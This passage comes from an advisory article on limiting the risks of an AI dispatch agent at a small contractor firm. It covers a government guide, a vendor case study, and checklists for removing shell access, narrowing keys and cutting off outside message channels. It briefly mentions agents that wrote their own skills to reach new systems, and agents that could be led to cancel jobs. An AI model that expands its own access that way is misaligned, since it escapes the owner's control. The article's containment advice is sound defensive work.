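The Australian Signals Directorate also wrote a guide for small businesses, with New Zealand's cyber security centre and an Australian small-business association. It is much easier to follow, and advises owners to decide what information staff may share with AI tools, check how vendors handle data, train staff, and keep a person involved in important decisions. For customer chatbots, it recommends collecting only essential data and having a contract that covers breach notification and guaranteed uptime.

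The guide notes that small businesses may lack strong data security because they have limited resources and expertise. An owner could work through its nine-point checklist in an evening by reading a vendor's terms and sending a few emails.

But the guide covers cloud tools such as ChatGPT, not agents with shell access. Its checklist deals with what data a tool collects, where the data is stored and who owns it, but not with what the tool can do or which keys it holds. The owner of the example firm could tick all nine boxes and still leave the agent able to cancel every job on Thursday. For a dispatch agent, the owner should also ask what it can change without approval and how to turn it off.

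### What the limits cost a firm

A serious objection to such limits is that they remove much of what makes an agent useful. The Forrester analyst decided against installing OpenClaw at home because no personal task justified that level of access, but saw dozens of uses at work right away. Some early users described agents that wrote their own skills to reach new systems, which an agent without a shell can't do. An owner may also reason that they lose jobs to unanswered calls every week, while an attack may never come.

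The agencies accept this loss. Until security practices mature, they advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". *AI in the Contractor's Back Office* (Jegede, 2026), a trade magazine article, similarly advises contractors to start small, automate routine tasks and keep control of critical decisions.

For dispatch, the loss may be smaller than the objection suggests. ServiceTitan (2026) describes one California customer, Esser Air Conditioning and Heating, which has eight technicians. Esser's staff at first changed about 40 percent of the assignments made by ServiceTitan's dispatch agent, and now change around 10 percent. For a firm with 40 jobs a day, changes would fall from 16 to four. Esser's office manager said the agent handles the dispatch board overnight and has the schedule ready in the morning.

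This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, with no comparison group and no count of mistakes. The 40 percent is not an error rate, because staff were still correcting technicians' skills and other settings. Some of the fall to 10 percent may come from people intervening less rather than from the agent improving, since the office manager said she sometimes doubts a choice and lets it stand. In her example, the agent had picked the best technician "for profit", who may not be the best one for the customer.

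Even so, the benefits in this account came from assigning technicians and filling the schedule inside the platform, and neither requires a shell on the office computer. Without a shell, a firm loses the agent's help with unplanned tasks, but the owner can give those to a separate agent that reads no messages from strangers and holds no customer records.

For messages from outside, the example firm would probably do best with a workflow that uses a model in one step, or with the platform's own agent if the vendor can explain what that agent may read and change. The workflow gives the owner more control but needs more upkeep than the platform's agent. A self-run agent makes sense on the booking line only if the firm has a contractor who will maintain it.

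### What takes an afternoon and what needs a contractor

If the example firm keeps its own agent for now, the owner can remove some of the worst risks in about three hours. The times below are rough estimates.

| Measure the owner can take | Minutes |
|---|---|
| List every key with its cancellation link; delete the forgotten hosting key | 45 |
| Install updates; turn off the shell, file tools, browser and scheduled jobs | 40 |
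| Turn on sign-in alerts; plant a fake key and an invented customer | 35 |
| Send questions to the platform vendor and the insurance broker | 30 |
| Put the model key in its own project with a spending cap | 20 |
| Turn off automatic top-ups for text messages | 10 |
| Try to open the control panel from a phone on mobile data | 10 |

Moving 3,000 entry codes out of the platform will take longer, but it needs patience rather than technical skill.

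The rest is work for a contractor. A firm that switches to its platform's own agent can avoid some of it.

| Contractor's work | Still needed with the platform's own agent? |
|---|---|
| Fixed functions under a separate login, with daily limits and approvals | No, but the owner should ask what limits the vendor offers |
| An outbound allowlist on the office router | Not for the agent |
| A booking form with menus, and a reader for emails and texts | Often not, if the platform has its own booking form |
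| Narrow platform keys | Yes, for every outside tool connected to the platform |
| Nightly backups with another provider, and a practice restore | Yes |

After the owner's afternoon of work, the agent can no longer run commands, but it can still use its platform key to look up all 3,000 customers and its messaging key to text anyone. The owner should disconnect the agent from all five incoming channels until the contractor has finished. In the meantime, the office can take bookings by phone or through the platform's own form.
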